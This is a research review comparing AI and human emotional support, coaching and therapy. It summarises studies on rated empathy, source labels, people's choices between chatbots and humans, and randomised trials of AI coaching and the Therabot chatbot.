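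In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, explains these results by comparing a language model to a crowd guessing a cow's weight. The average guess is usually closer than most of the individual guesses because the errors cancel out. Similarly, a model trained on millions of consoling messages produces something near the consensus, without the clumsy remarks that an individual makes. On this account, the experiments compare one person with a blend of many people.

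The advantage also depends on the emotion. University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies with 1,233 participants, who read messages about everyday upsets such as missing a promotion. AI messages seemed more supportive than human ones when the situation involved anger or fear, but the two did equally well when it involved sadness. Chaplains mostly see people in grief, so the advantage may not apply to much of their work. The researchers also found that adding or removing validation made no difference to how helpful a message was, but specific practical suggestions, such as a breathing exercise, made messages more helpful whether a human or AI had written them. The reassurance in nearly every chatbot reply may therefore help people less than the advice that follows it.

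### What changes when people know the source

Clients usually know whether they are talking to a person. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 people in total, that tested whether this affects how people respond to a reply. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* sets out to repeat one of them, in which participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. The researchers told some that an AI was writing it and others that another participant was, but an AI wrote every reply. People who thought a human had written their reply found it more empathic and, according to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), more supportive.

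Empathy can mean understanding someone's feelings, sharing them, or caring enough to want to help. According to a Harvard summary, when the researchers prompted the AI to show only that it understood, participants rated the reply almost the same under either label. The AI label lowered ratings when the reply expressed shared feeling or concern. Participants seem to have accepted that software can describe their situation correctly but not that it cares. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggests that people value empathy partly because it takes the giver time and effort, which a chatbot doesn't spend. This is close to Imas's point about the scarcity of a therapist's attention.

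A later pair of experiments found a less consistent penalty for an AI label. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, took 100 pieces of advice for a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4, and labelled each as human or AI regardless of who wrote it. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, AI advice scored higher on overall quality (d = 0.41) and the label had no significant effect. But the researchers had to exclude nearly a third of the original participants because they could not recall the label. In the second experiment, with 500 participants, every page showed the label beside a picture of a person or a robot. AI advice again scored higher on quality (d = 0.53), but an AI label lowered the quality score by 0.26 standard deviations and the score for sharing the friend's emotions by 0.21.

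The first experiment also allows a comparison under honest labels, which is closer to a client's real choice. The scores are out of 5:

| What participants rated | Human advice, labelled human | AI advice, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.91 |
| Understanding the friend's feelings | 3.58 | 3.98 |
| Sharing the friend's feelings | 3.46 | 3.23 |
| Wanting to help | 3.96 | 4.13 |

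AI advice scored higher than human advice on every measure except shared feeling, even when its source was disclosed. AI advice labelled as human received the highest quality score, 4.13. A tarot reader who sells readings by text and secretly pastes them from ChatGPT could therefore benefit both from the AI's advantage and from clients' belief that a person wrote them.

Trainee therapists reacted much more strongly to labels. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain showed 84 clinical psychology students three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three written by a customised ChatGPT. With the sources hidden, the students rated the AI excerpts higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. They also preferred the AI excerpts when the researchers swapped the labels and they believed those excerpts were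 human, but they preferred the real therapists when the researchers revealed the true sources.

Dolan gives no effect sizes, but the label's effect was evidently large enough to reverse the ranking, whereas labels didn't reverse the quality ranking in Festor's experiments. The students were training for the job the chatbot was imitating, and by the last phase they had just learned that the researchers had misled them. Both could have made them harsher on the AI. With only three excerpts of each kind, one dull session could also have lowered the human average. The study is good evidence that future therapists care who is speaking, but it doesn't show that their clients care as much.

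The evidence is too mixed to tell whether the penalty is shrinking as people get used to chatbots, as Festor and colleagues suggest it may be. Rubin's participants received replies about their own troubles and answered several questions on each kind of empathy, while Festor's judged advice meant for somebody else and answered only one. Either difference could produce a smaller penalty without any change in public attitudes. Many participants in the Manchester studies guessed correctly that a message came from AI, and they seemed to benefit no less than the others. Researchers would have to repeat the same experiment over several years to measure a trend. For now, the penalty looks modest for general readers and most persistent for claims to feel or care.

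### One reply and a year of sessions

Nearly all these experiments consist of one message and one reply, whereas a weekly therapy client might have 40 sessions in a year. APS Observer's *Teaching*, which summarises the 23 studies in Ong's review, notes that few lasted long enough to resemble a real relationship. Someone who reads a single AI reply can't notice that the next 40 follow the same pattern. Human replies in Gueorguieva's samples varied more, which lowers their ratings when one is awkward but might keep a long conversation interesting. The experiments are too short to show whether regular users would tire of the AI's pattern or find it soothing and stop thinking about the label.

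Rating single replies also gives little credit for questions. In Gueorguieva's first study, no model asked the poster a question in more than 11% of its replies. The therapist's question about the "silly" diary led to the client's "wild dog", but raters who saw only the question would probably score it well below three warm paragraphs, because its value depended on the client's answer.

Another difference is that paying clients choose their practitioner. Many leave a coach or therapist who responds badly and keep one who responds well, so the one they end up with probably responds better than the average human writer in an experiment. But a client who can afford only one trial session may be stuck with an average practitioner or a worse one.

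A high empathy score also doesn't show that the reply helped. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his brother is stealing from him and that he plans to cut off contact. He will probably feel heard if the chatbot calls his anger understandable. Asking whether he has checked the bank statements may irritate him, but it could save the relationship if he is wrong. Ong warns that validating language can be very harmful in the wrong context, such as when a person is considering suicide.

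Thornton compares empathic AI to a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that helps because of what the patient believes about it, and argues that even a clear benefit might not justify using such AI. The comparison fits Rubin's results, in which the same words seemed more caring when participants believed a person had written them. It fits the Manchester results less well, because practical suggestions there helped regardless of the source. Forer's warning to clinicians that a client's approval is weak evidence for a method applies to both sets of results. Finding out whether people get better requires measuring their symptoms or progress, as treatment trials do.

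## Experiments on choosing between a human and an AI

People who rate empathic replies in experiments usually can't choose who writes them, whereas clients can. Yaoxi Shi of Imperial College Business School and colleagues studied the choice between human and AI support in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, released in August 2026. They recruited 1,951 people online for their first three studies.

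In all three studies, participants wrote about an emotional experience from the past month, rated how it would feel to share it with an AI and with another participant, and said which they would prefer. In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to a five-minute text chat with an AI or a human, regardless of their preference, and told them which they were getting. The AI was GPT-4o in one of these studies and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners had no training, and they and the AI were both instructed to be supportive and empathetic.

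Between 63% and 76% of participants chose the AI, depending on the study. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive (d = 0.43) but also more judgmental (d = 0.71). However, those who chose the AI expected almost as much support from it as from a human (d = 0.06) and far less judgment (d = 1.17). Those who chose a human expected much more support from a human than from the AI (d = 1.40) and no more judgment. So people seem to have chosen the AI mainly to avoid being judged.

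### Who liked the conversation

Among people who chose the AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied with the conversation, on a seven-point scale, than those who got a human. People who wanted a human but got the AI rated it about the same as others rated the human listeners, but were roughly half a point more satisfied. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference probably came from the participants' expectations.

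Shi and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage in emotional support is concentrated among people who prefer it. This conclusion applies to conversations in which people know they are talking to an AI. In blind experiments, such as many of those in Ong's review, raters don't know the source of a response, so they can't mark it down for coming from an AI.

The main limit of these studies is that the human listeners were untrained strangers, each paid $3.40 for the whole session. They wrote about 15 words a message, compared with about 57 for the AI. A therapist, a coach or a friend who already knew the story would presumably have done better. Fear of judgment may also matter less with a professional. In *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, people expected about as much embarrassment from seeking help from an AI as from a therapist, and they expected more emotional support from the therapist.

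The comparison favoured the humans in one respect. The researchers excluded about 23% of the people assigned to human conversations and 11% of those assigned to the AI, because a partner had dropped out, the technology had failed or someone had sent too few messages. The results therefore leave out many cases in which nobody answered, which is one reason people turn to chatbots.

### What five minutes changed

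The researchers then asked participants whom they would want to talk to the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that one experience with a source makes people more likely to choose it again.

Before the chat, 358 of the 529 people who talked to the AI (67.7%) preferred an AI, as did 258 of the 415 who talked to a human (62.2%). Five minutes with the AI raised that preference by about 2 points, while five minutes with a stranger lowered it by about 17. These changes are approximate because the questions before and after the chat were worded slightly differently. Most of the gap between the groups afterwards seems to come from people warming to a human listener, even though they enjoyed the conversation less than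 people who chose and got the AI. They also found the strangers much less judgmental than they had feared (d = 1.02). Some people who prefer a chatbot may change their minds if they try talking to a person.

### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial run with OpenAI, which gave them access to the conversation data. Participants used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to daily prompts on personal topics, daily prompts on non-personal topics, or conversations about anything they liked. Within each group, some people typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some talked to an expressive one. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed enough of the tasks and surveys to be included in the analysis.

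At the start and end of the trial, participants ticked whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both for talking about personal issues. At the start, 82.1% ticked a human and only 25.4% a chatbot, almost the reverse of the results in the short experiments. The most likely reason is that nobody told them the human would be a stranger, so they could think of a sister or a therapist. After 28 days, the share who ticked a human had fallen to 76.5%, and the share who ticked a chatbot had risen to 31.9%.

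| Daily conversations | Chose AI, start | Chose AI, end | Chose a human, start | Chose a human, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal prompts | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal prompts | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Familiarity alone doesn't explain the shift towards AI, because the group with non-personal prompts also used ChatGPT every day and its preferences hardly changed. People shifted towards AI only when their conversations could become personal, though it may not have taken many such conversations. Preference for AI rose almost as much in the group that could discuss anything as in the group with personal prompts, although about 10% of the first group's conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43% of the second's.

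Before the month began, 31.6% of the group with personal prompts would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the group with non-personal prompts. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference between randomly assigned groups of about 330 people, so the results call for some caution. People who disliked confiding in software may have been more likely to drop out of the group that had to do it every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference and still found a clear difference, but the people who stayed may also have been the easiest to persuade.

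They also found that people were more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings. Validation may lead people to prefer AI, or people who already like a chatbot may tell it more about their feelings and so receive more validation.

### Where people kept choosing the human

Experiments can also find that most people choose a human when the human is a stranger. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. For each one, they chose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI" and received a reply that really came from that source. In a fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received real replies to up to two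 of them.

Across the four studies, participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI replies higher. The gap in ratings was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when research assistants had written the human replies. It was 0.26 when people received replies about their own lives, and about 0.2 when the human replies came from crisis responders and other writers selected for quality. Participants also thought the AI had put in more effort.

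This fits Shi's finding, though Wenger and colleagues call it a paradox. Participants saw an AI reply only after choosing the AI, so the ratings came from people who wanted one at that moment. It is harder to explain why most of Wenger's participants chose the human and most of Shi's chose the AI. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people think about being judged, whereas Wenger's participants only received a written reply. If so, people prefer a chatbot to a stranger mainly when they would have to talk to the stranger live.

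People may prefer a human professional even when an AI is better informed. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, researchers asked patients who were about to consent to surgery to choose between a human doctor with lower-quality information and an AI with much better information but no doctor. Patients preferred the doctor, and their preference didn't change during the consultation, even in the groups that used ChatGPT under a doctor's supervision. Judging by the published statistics, each group had only about 12 patients, so the study could easily have missed a modest shift. Surgery is also very different from counselling, though in both cases some people want a person who is accountable for the advice.

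### After a taste of AI therapy

*A brief therapeutic conversation with AI* reports two experiments with 1,175 people. Participants described a personal challenge they might take to a therapist. Some then talked to GPT-4 Turbo acting as a psychotherapist and practical problem-solver, and others to the same model acting as a neutral interviewer. Those who had the therapeutic conversation reported feeling better about their challenge. They also became more willing to use AI for therapy and less willing to seek it from a human clinician.

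The comparison with a neutral interviewer is a strength, because it suggests that the help itself, and not merely the novelty of chatting to a machine, changed people's intentions. The result may not mean that many therapists would lose clients. According to the paper's full title, the conversation reduced intentions to "exclusively" seek human therapy. Someone who moved from wanting only a therapist to wanting both a therapist and an AI would count towards that fall but might still book a therapist. People whose problem has eased also have less reason to seek further help, and an intention stated minutes after a good conversation may not last.

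People are much less open to AI when it is part of a human service. Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* describes a study in which Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell asked 201 adults to rate the acceptability of several imagined versions of therapy. Therapy without AI scored 6.57 out of 7. If the therapist openly used AI to help with the conversation, the score fell to about 3.7 for text sessions and 3.5 for live online ones. If the therapist hid it, both scores were below 2.

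Most of these people weren't seeking therapy, and patients might be more forgiving of a therapist they already liked. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people who pay a therapist expect the therapist to do the listening, and they could use an AI themselves for almost nothing. Tarot clients might react the same way if they discovered that their reader was pasting from ChatGPT.

### Prices on imaginary therapists

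The German study that estimated the monetary value people place on human therapists was a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical treatments. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, found 27 such studies of AI in health care. Only three covered mental health, and only ten estimated what people would give up in money or time.

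In their review, Zhang and colleagues found that effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI they examined, but the options in the German study by Jagemann and colleagues did not specify it. Some people who chose a psychotherapist over AI may have assumed that a psychotherapist works better. If so, part of the apparent preference for a human is a preference for better expected results, and it could shrink if people came to believe that AI works as well.

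The options in the German experiment also left out AI's main practical advantage, which is avoiding the long wait for therapy. Feedback came either within an hour or within three days, and this difference accounted for only 4% of the decision. Germans wait about 142 days on average between a first consultation and the start of therapy, so waiting time may matter much more in practice than it did in the experiment.

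Preferences also depend on the problem. Wang, Yin and Lv (2026), in *Bridging the Human–AI Trust Gap*, asked 200 people in China to imagine either sudden stress at work or a severe, recurrent depression affecting them or someone close. Participants expected AI counselling to be more effective than a human expert for work stress (d = 0.75), but expected the human to be far more effective for severe depression (d = 3.67). The descriptions also gave prices, with human treatment starting at 50,000 yuan and AI at 199 yuan a month. Price may explain part of the result, since few people would think a 50,000-yuan package suitable for sudden stress at work.

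Wang and colleagues also measured willingness to buy in a separate experiment with another 200 people, who saw no prices. Willingness averaged 5.85 out of 7 for human counselling and 4.64 for AI. These averages are hard to use because a person can be very willing to buy something at 50 yuan and not at all at 500. The paper also words the question as being about the AI service, so it is unclear what question the people offered a human expert answered.

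In *Trade-offs in mental health support*, Neuendorf, Angermayr and Scherr (2026) asked 1,011 American adults what they wanted from each type of provider, but did not ask them to choose between a human and an AI. Respondents especially wanted continued support after the consultation from clinicians they see in person, and attentive listening from chatbots and other online sources. A therapist who offers only a weekly hour may therefore be leaving out something clients value, which a chatbot could supply cheaply.

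### What real payments would show

People's stated preference for humans seems to weaken but persist after they use AI. After a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, 72.3% of participants said they would take a personal issue to a human, down from 82.6%. Since 43.2% said they would take it to a chatbot, at least 15.5% must have chosen both. The trial can't show whether the decline would have continued for a year or reversed once the daily reminders stopped. None of these experiments show whether people went on to see a therapist, friend or fortune teller less often.

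A test with real payments could borrow a method from *PRISM-X* (2026), in which participants bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants. The researchers picked one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least its cost price got access at that price. Nobody else paid anything. Bids determined whether participants bought access but not the price, so they had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them. Suppose a session is worth $70 to a client. If she bids $100 and the price is $90, she overpays by $20. If she bids $50 and the price is $60, she misses a session that would have left her $10 better off.

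To apply this to counsel, researchers would ask people to bid for an hour with a qualified therapist or an experienced tarot reader, and separately for a month of a chatbot. They would then randomly assign people to a few weeks with the human, the chatbot or neither, and take the bids again. If the average bid for the human fell from $80 to $60 while the average for the chatbot rose from $10 to $15, the premium for a human would have fallen from $70 to $45. The researchers could limit the cost by honouring one bid in ten, chosen at random after everyone had bid. They would have to exclude people in crisis, who shouldn't lose access to care because they bid too little.

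Bids in a study could differ from ordinary spending, especially where an insurer usually pays for therapy. Researchers would therefore need to follow participants for several months afterwards and count the sessions they booked at full price.

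## Trials of AI coaching against human coaching

People's preferences don't show which provider does the job better. Effectiveness is easier to test in coaching than in tarot or pastoral care because the client and coach agree at the start on what would count as success. If a student wants to raise their average mark to 75%, researchers can ask some months later how much progress they have made.

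### Two trials, two years apart

Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022) compared two trials in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*. Both recruited undergraduates at a British business school and lasted ten months. The first began in October 2017 and randomly assigned 105 students to a human coach and 105 to no coaching. The second began in November 2019 and gave 134 students access to Vici, the scripted chatbot, and gave another 134 no coaching.

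Each student named two challenging goals and regularly rated how far they had achieved each one and how difficult it was. The researchers multiplied the two ratings, so progress on a hard goal counted for more, and averaged the results. The human coaches held six monthly one-hour sessions over Skype. Vici, which students could use whenever they liked, worked by text message. It asked why a goal mattered and whether it was feasible, got the student to commit to specific actions, and in later chats asked about progress and obstacles.

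Scores started between 26 and 28 in all four groups. When the human coaching ended after six months, both coached groups had gained about 6 points more than their control groups. Three months later, the lead was about 7 points for Vici's students and under 2 for the human-coached students. Terblanche and colleagues concluded that Vici had equalled the human coaches, and suggested that its constant availability had helped. But the human-coached students' lead shrank because their control group's score rose from 33.5 to 37.7, while their own score hardly fell.

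Students were randomly assigned within each trial but not between the 2017 and 2019 trials, so the two coached groups may not be comparable. The second trial overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted many students' plans for exams and jobs. It also lost far more students. Of the 105 students with a human coach, 94 provided complete data, compared with only 75 of the 134 with Vici. Vici's control group shrank just as much, to 73, so the chatbot probably didn't cause the dropout. Still, the Vici results describe only the more persistent half of its students. The two coached groups' scores never differed significantly, but this doesn't prove that the two kinds of coaching were equally good, because a trial can miss a real difference.

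Students who used Vici more also made more progress toward their goals (d = 0.52). The chatbot may have helped them, or more motivated students may have both used it more and worked harder at their goals.

### A direct comparison

A later trial tested human coaches and a chatbot against the same control group. De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026), in *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*, studied 114 managers and directors, nearly all from one international education company. In May 2024, one group had four weekly one-hour Zoom sessions with an accredited coach. The coaches averaged 14.5 years' experience. The researchers asked a second group to spend an hour a week with a chatbot on WhatsApp. The control group waited until June and then got the same human coaching.

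At the end of May, leaders with a human coach rated their success on their first goal at 65% on average, compared with 55% for the chatbot group and 50% for the waiting list. The table gives each group's difference from the waiting list as an effect size. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, and a negative figure for stress means less stress.

| Outcome | Human coach, everyone assigned | Chatbot, everyone assigned | Human coach, participants only | Chatbot, users only |
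|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on first goal | 0.63* | 0.20 | 0.70* | 0.42 |
| Success on second goal | 0.75* | 0.22 | 0.83* | 0.25 |
| Confidence in own abilities | 0.58* | 0.66* | 0.59* | 0.70* |
| Perceived stress | −0.52* | 0.01 | −0.52* | −0.06 |
| Mental hardiness | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Human coaching outperformed the waiting list on goals and stress, but the chatbot did not. When the waiting-list group got its human coaches in June, its success on the first goal also rose significantly, which makes it less likely that the May result was due to chance.

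Confidence is the exception, but De Haan and colleagues discount the chatbot group's advantage because that group's confidence had barely changed since April (d = 0.05) and the advantage disappeared when they adjusted for other factors. This is reasonable, but the two coached groups finished with almost identical scores, 20.40 and 20.38. If the chatbot group's score was due to chance, the human-coached group's score may have been partly due to chance too.

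The table also doesn't compare the human coaches with the chatbot directly. One group can differ significantly from a control group while another doesn't, even if the two don't differ significantly from each other. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the human coaches were ahead of the chatbot by about 0.4 standard deviations on the first goal and 0.5 on the second. With fewer than 40 people in each group, only the second gap would count as statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that these coaches helped, but weaker evidence of how much better they were than the chatbot.

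### The leaders who never opened the chatbot

Twelve of the 37 people assigned to the chatbot never used it, while only one of the 38 assigned to a human coach did not take up the sessions. Four of the 12 asked for a human coach instead, and the researchers arranged this in June.

De Haan and colleagues sent reminders until everyone had filled in the May questionnaires, including people who had had no coaching. This let them analyse the results in two ways. The main analysis keeps all 37 people in the chatbot group, including the four who had asked to switch, so it measures the effect of offering staff a chatbot, which is what an employer would want to know. The four had not yet met a human coach when they answered in May, so their move couldn't affect those results, but it does make the July results harder to interpret. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the waiting list, 42 in the description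 of the trial and 39 in the results.

The second analysis excludes everyone who didn't take part. The chatbot's effect on the first goal then doubles to 0.42, which is still not statistically significant. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that dropout didn't distort their findings. But if the true effect were 0.42, a comparison of 25 users with 37 people on the waiting list would detect it only a little over a third of the time. The figure could also overstate the chatbot's effect, because the 25 who kept using it may have been more motivated than the 12 who didn't.

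The result does not benefit the chatbot's commercial backer. Terblanche develops AI coaches and has a commercial interest in the one the trial used. De Haan works at a business school that accredits human coaches, but he reports no conflict of interest.

### How far the result reaches

The chatbot followed a script, and a language model filled in questions and summaries to suit the conversation. The chatbot worked only in text and dealt only with goals. Chatbots have improved a great deal since May 2024, so the trial is a poor guide to what a current voice-based coach could do. However, 12 leaders never started, and a better model alone would not have helped them.

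Leaders used the chatbot for an average of 4.8 sessions of about 18 minutes, or roughly 86 minutes over the month, although the researchers had asked for four hours. The human coaches therefore probably gave far more coaching, and some of their advantage may come from the extra time. However, leaders who spent longer with the chatbot did no better on their goals. It may take an appointment with a person to get a busy manager to spend an hour on a problem, in which case the extra time is part of what the human coach provides.

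De Haan and colleagues didn't publish their analysis plan beforehand, so readers can't check whether they chose the most favourable outcomes afterwards. The leaders also knew which kind of coach they had, and the company had advertised free coaching by experienced, qualified coaches. Those who got a WhatsApp bot instead may have been disappointed and rated their progress lower. Self-ratings are an uncertain measure of progress anyway, since line managers' ratings of the same goals correlated with the leaders' own at only .18 for the first goal and .29 for the second.

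De Haan and colleagues cite Barger's *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (2025) to argue that disappointment didn't explain the result. Barger gave 52 American graduate students a one-hour Zoom session with one of five professional coaches. Half saw the coach's face. The other half saw a cartoon-like avatar with a slightly robotic voice and believed they were talking to an AI, though the coach was speaking through it. The coaches mostly didn't know which version the student was seeing.

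Students rated their working alliance with the supposed AI at 72.7 out of 84 on average, and with the visible human at 74.5. The difference was not significant, but the study had 52 participants and Barger had calculated that the test needed 102. The true gap could be anywhere from almost 7 points in the human's favour to 3 in the AI's. Some students said they felt safer with the avatar than with previous coaches because it didn't seem to judge them, much like the people in Shi's experiments who chose an AI.

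Barger's experiment tests the label effect over a whole conversation, and the label seems to have done the coach little harm. It can't show how well software coaches, because the coach was human. It only partly answers the objection about disappointment, because Barger's students got an expert's full attention whatever they believed. The leaders with the chatbot rated their working alliance at 40 out of 84, or 43 if non-users are left out. The gap between 43 and 73 suggests that what the chatbot said mattered more than its being an AI, although the two studies used slightly different questionnaires and very different clients.

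Interviews suggest that a newer AI coach has the same weakness. Nam and Choi (2026), in *Coaching presence as the foundation for the working alliance in AI coaching*, interviewed 15 South Korean human resources leaders before and after a 40-minute session with an AI coach in early 2025. The leaders said it was quick to clarify goals and suggest tasks, but they felt little bond with it and little commitment to the tasks. Even those new to coaching who liked its efficiency at first later missed having a partner. Five of the 15 were certified coaches, as was the interviewer, so the group may have judged the AI by professional coaching standards. All 15 worked on one of three set scenarios, which would also make people less committed to the tasks.

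### Feeling answerable to a chatbot

Many clients hire a coach partly because they know someone will ask next week whether they did what they promised. This felt accountability is the client's sense of having to answer to someone for their progress. It differs from the accountability of licensed therapists, who must answer to their clients. A chatbot has no such accountability to the client, but it might still make the client feel accountable.

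*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports a preregistered trial with 517 working adults in Britain and the United States. Everyone set three goals for the coming month. One group talked for about 22 minutes to "Leon", a career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Another group answered written questions on the same subjects, such as which activities gave them energy. A third group only typed in their goals.

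Two weeks later, the Leon group reported more progress than those who had only typed in their goals (d = 0.33), but not significantly more than those who had answered the written questions (d = 0.08). Much of the benefit of a first coaching session may come from spending 20 minutes thinking about what one wants, which a free worksheet can prompt.

Leon did make people feel more accountable, by 0.43 standard deviations compared with the written questions and 0.68 compared with no support. Participants rated statements such as how strongly they felt the system would hold them to their goals. Schimpf and colleagues argue that this feeling helped people make progress. The Leon group scored 0.51 points higher on accountability than the group given written questions, on a seven-point scale, and each extra point was associated with about 0.29 points more progress. Multiplying the two gives 0.15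 points of progress through accountability, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.31.

The paper's title overstates this result. The researchers randomized who used Leon, but not how accountable people felt, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and get more done. In the comparison with no support, where Leon clearly helped, the same calculation showed no significant effect through accountability. The feeling may also fade, since people who repeatedly ignore a chatbot's reminders will learn that nothing happens. Average felt accountability across all three groups fell from 3.5 to 3.1 in two weeks.

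Dropout probably made the written questionnaire look more effective than it was. Of the 517 people, 323 completed both stages and passed the attention checks. The questionnaire group lost 53 people in the first session because the app made them spend at least 20 minutes on it. Those who stayed were presumably more patient than average, and patience helps people with their goals.

In human coaching, feeling accountable seems to go with warmth from the coach. *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* reports that clients of human health coaches described feeling accountable and believing that the coach was invested in them, even when they only exchanged texts. Some chatbot users liked the lack of judgment, while others found the bots patronising or felt lonely using them. Nobody has yet compared how accountable people feel to a human coach and to an AI over several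 months.

### Where the AI kept more people

The best result for AI comes from a health coaching trial with more than three times as many people as de Haan's. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 overweight American adults with prediabetes (raised blood sugar that often leads to diabetes) to one of two year-long programmes. In one, trained coaches held remote sessions, weekly for 16 weeks and then less often. In the other, an app linked to a digital scale sent personalised advice and prompts, with no human coach, according to *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*.

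*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that after a year, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met the trial's combined target for weight, exercise and blood sugar. The researchers designed the trial to show that the app was not worse than human coaching by more than a set margin, and it did. This is stronger evidence of similar results than the lack of a significant difference between two groups of students. Weight and blood sugar measurements also don't depend on how a client feels about the coach. However, the trial had no untreated group, so it can't show by itself how much either programme achieved.

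Dropout was lower with the AI than with human coaches, the reverse of the leaders' trial. In *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, 93.4% of those referred to the app started the programme and 63.9% completed it, compared with 82.7% and 50.3% for the human coaches. An app fits around a job more easily than 16 weekly appointments do. These programmes also usually meet in groups and follow a set curriculum, so the human coach gives less individual attention than an executive coach does. AI seems to retain more clients than human coaches when it replaces a class, but fewer when it replaces private sessions with an expert.

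A human coach may still improve an AI app's results. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a study of a weight-loss app whose customers lost about 5 pounds in three months with a human coach and AI, and a little under 3 pounds with AI alone. If customers chose their own plan, those who paid for a human coach were probably already more determined, which would explain part of the difference.

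### Which coaching tasks software can do

Chatbots can help people set more specific goals. In Schimpf's trial, Leon's clients wrote goals that scored 2.0 out of 4 for having a date and a measurable result, against 0.9 for people who answered the written questions and 0.8 for people who had no support. An AI scored the goals without being told which group each came from. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports an earlier experiment with 543 people, in which a chatbot's guidance and feedback improved people's goals and their plans for acting on them but did not make people more committed to the goals or more likely to intend to act.

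Routine check-ins also look automatable, as do standard programmes that give everyone much the same advice. Terblanche and colleagues warned in 2022 that chatbots could replace coaches who work through a set model, and the later trials support that warning. A coach whose sessions are mainly a goal template and a progress review now competes with an app that does both for almost nothing and needs no licence.

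Getting a reluctant client to start, keeping them committed and easing their stress look harder to automate. After the leaders' trial, the company paid for quite a few of them to continue with their human coaches. This is a rare case in this field of people choosing a human and somebody paying for it, although it would be stronger evidence if the leaders had paid themselves. De Haan and colleagues suggest that AI coaching may suit junior employees, who rarely get a coach. If so, most of its users would be new clients, like Ana, rather than clients taken from human coaches.

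A larger trial, *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching* (De Vaan, Lobo and Srivastava, 2026), is under way with about 200 employees of a large financial firm. Half are assigned to certified human coaches and half to a coaching platform's generative AI. The trial was registered in June 2026 and has no results yet, because the coaching runs until March 2027 and the trial ends that July. Supervisors will rate the employees' job performance before and after the coaching, which should be more informative than self-ratings. The researchers will count all employees in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they take part.

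The trial has no uncoached group, so if the two groups do equally well, it won't show whether both kinds of coaching worked or neither did. It can reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, roughly the gap between human and chatbot on the leaders' first goal. Its working-alliance questionnaire covers agreement on goals and tasks but leaves out the bond between coach and client, which Nam and Choi's interviewees missed most.

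## Trials of AI counselling and personal advice

Therapy trials usually measure symptoms with questionnaires that researchers have used for decades, so their results are easier to compare than coaching clients' ratings of their own goals. In March 2025 the journal NEJM AI published the first randomised controlled trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College had been developing the chatbot, Therabot, since 2019 and had trained it on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT).

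### Therabot against a waiting list

The trial enrolled 210 American adults with clinically significant symptoms of depression (142 people) or generalised anxiety (116), or at high risk of an eating disorder (89). Many had more than one of these problems. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that the researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

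National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, reports changes on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Researchers regard a fall of 5 points as clinically meaningful. After four weeks, the average score had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. Therabot's advantage on anxiety was 0.84 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. On worries about weight, it was 0.82 and 0.63. Only seven people dropped out.

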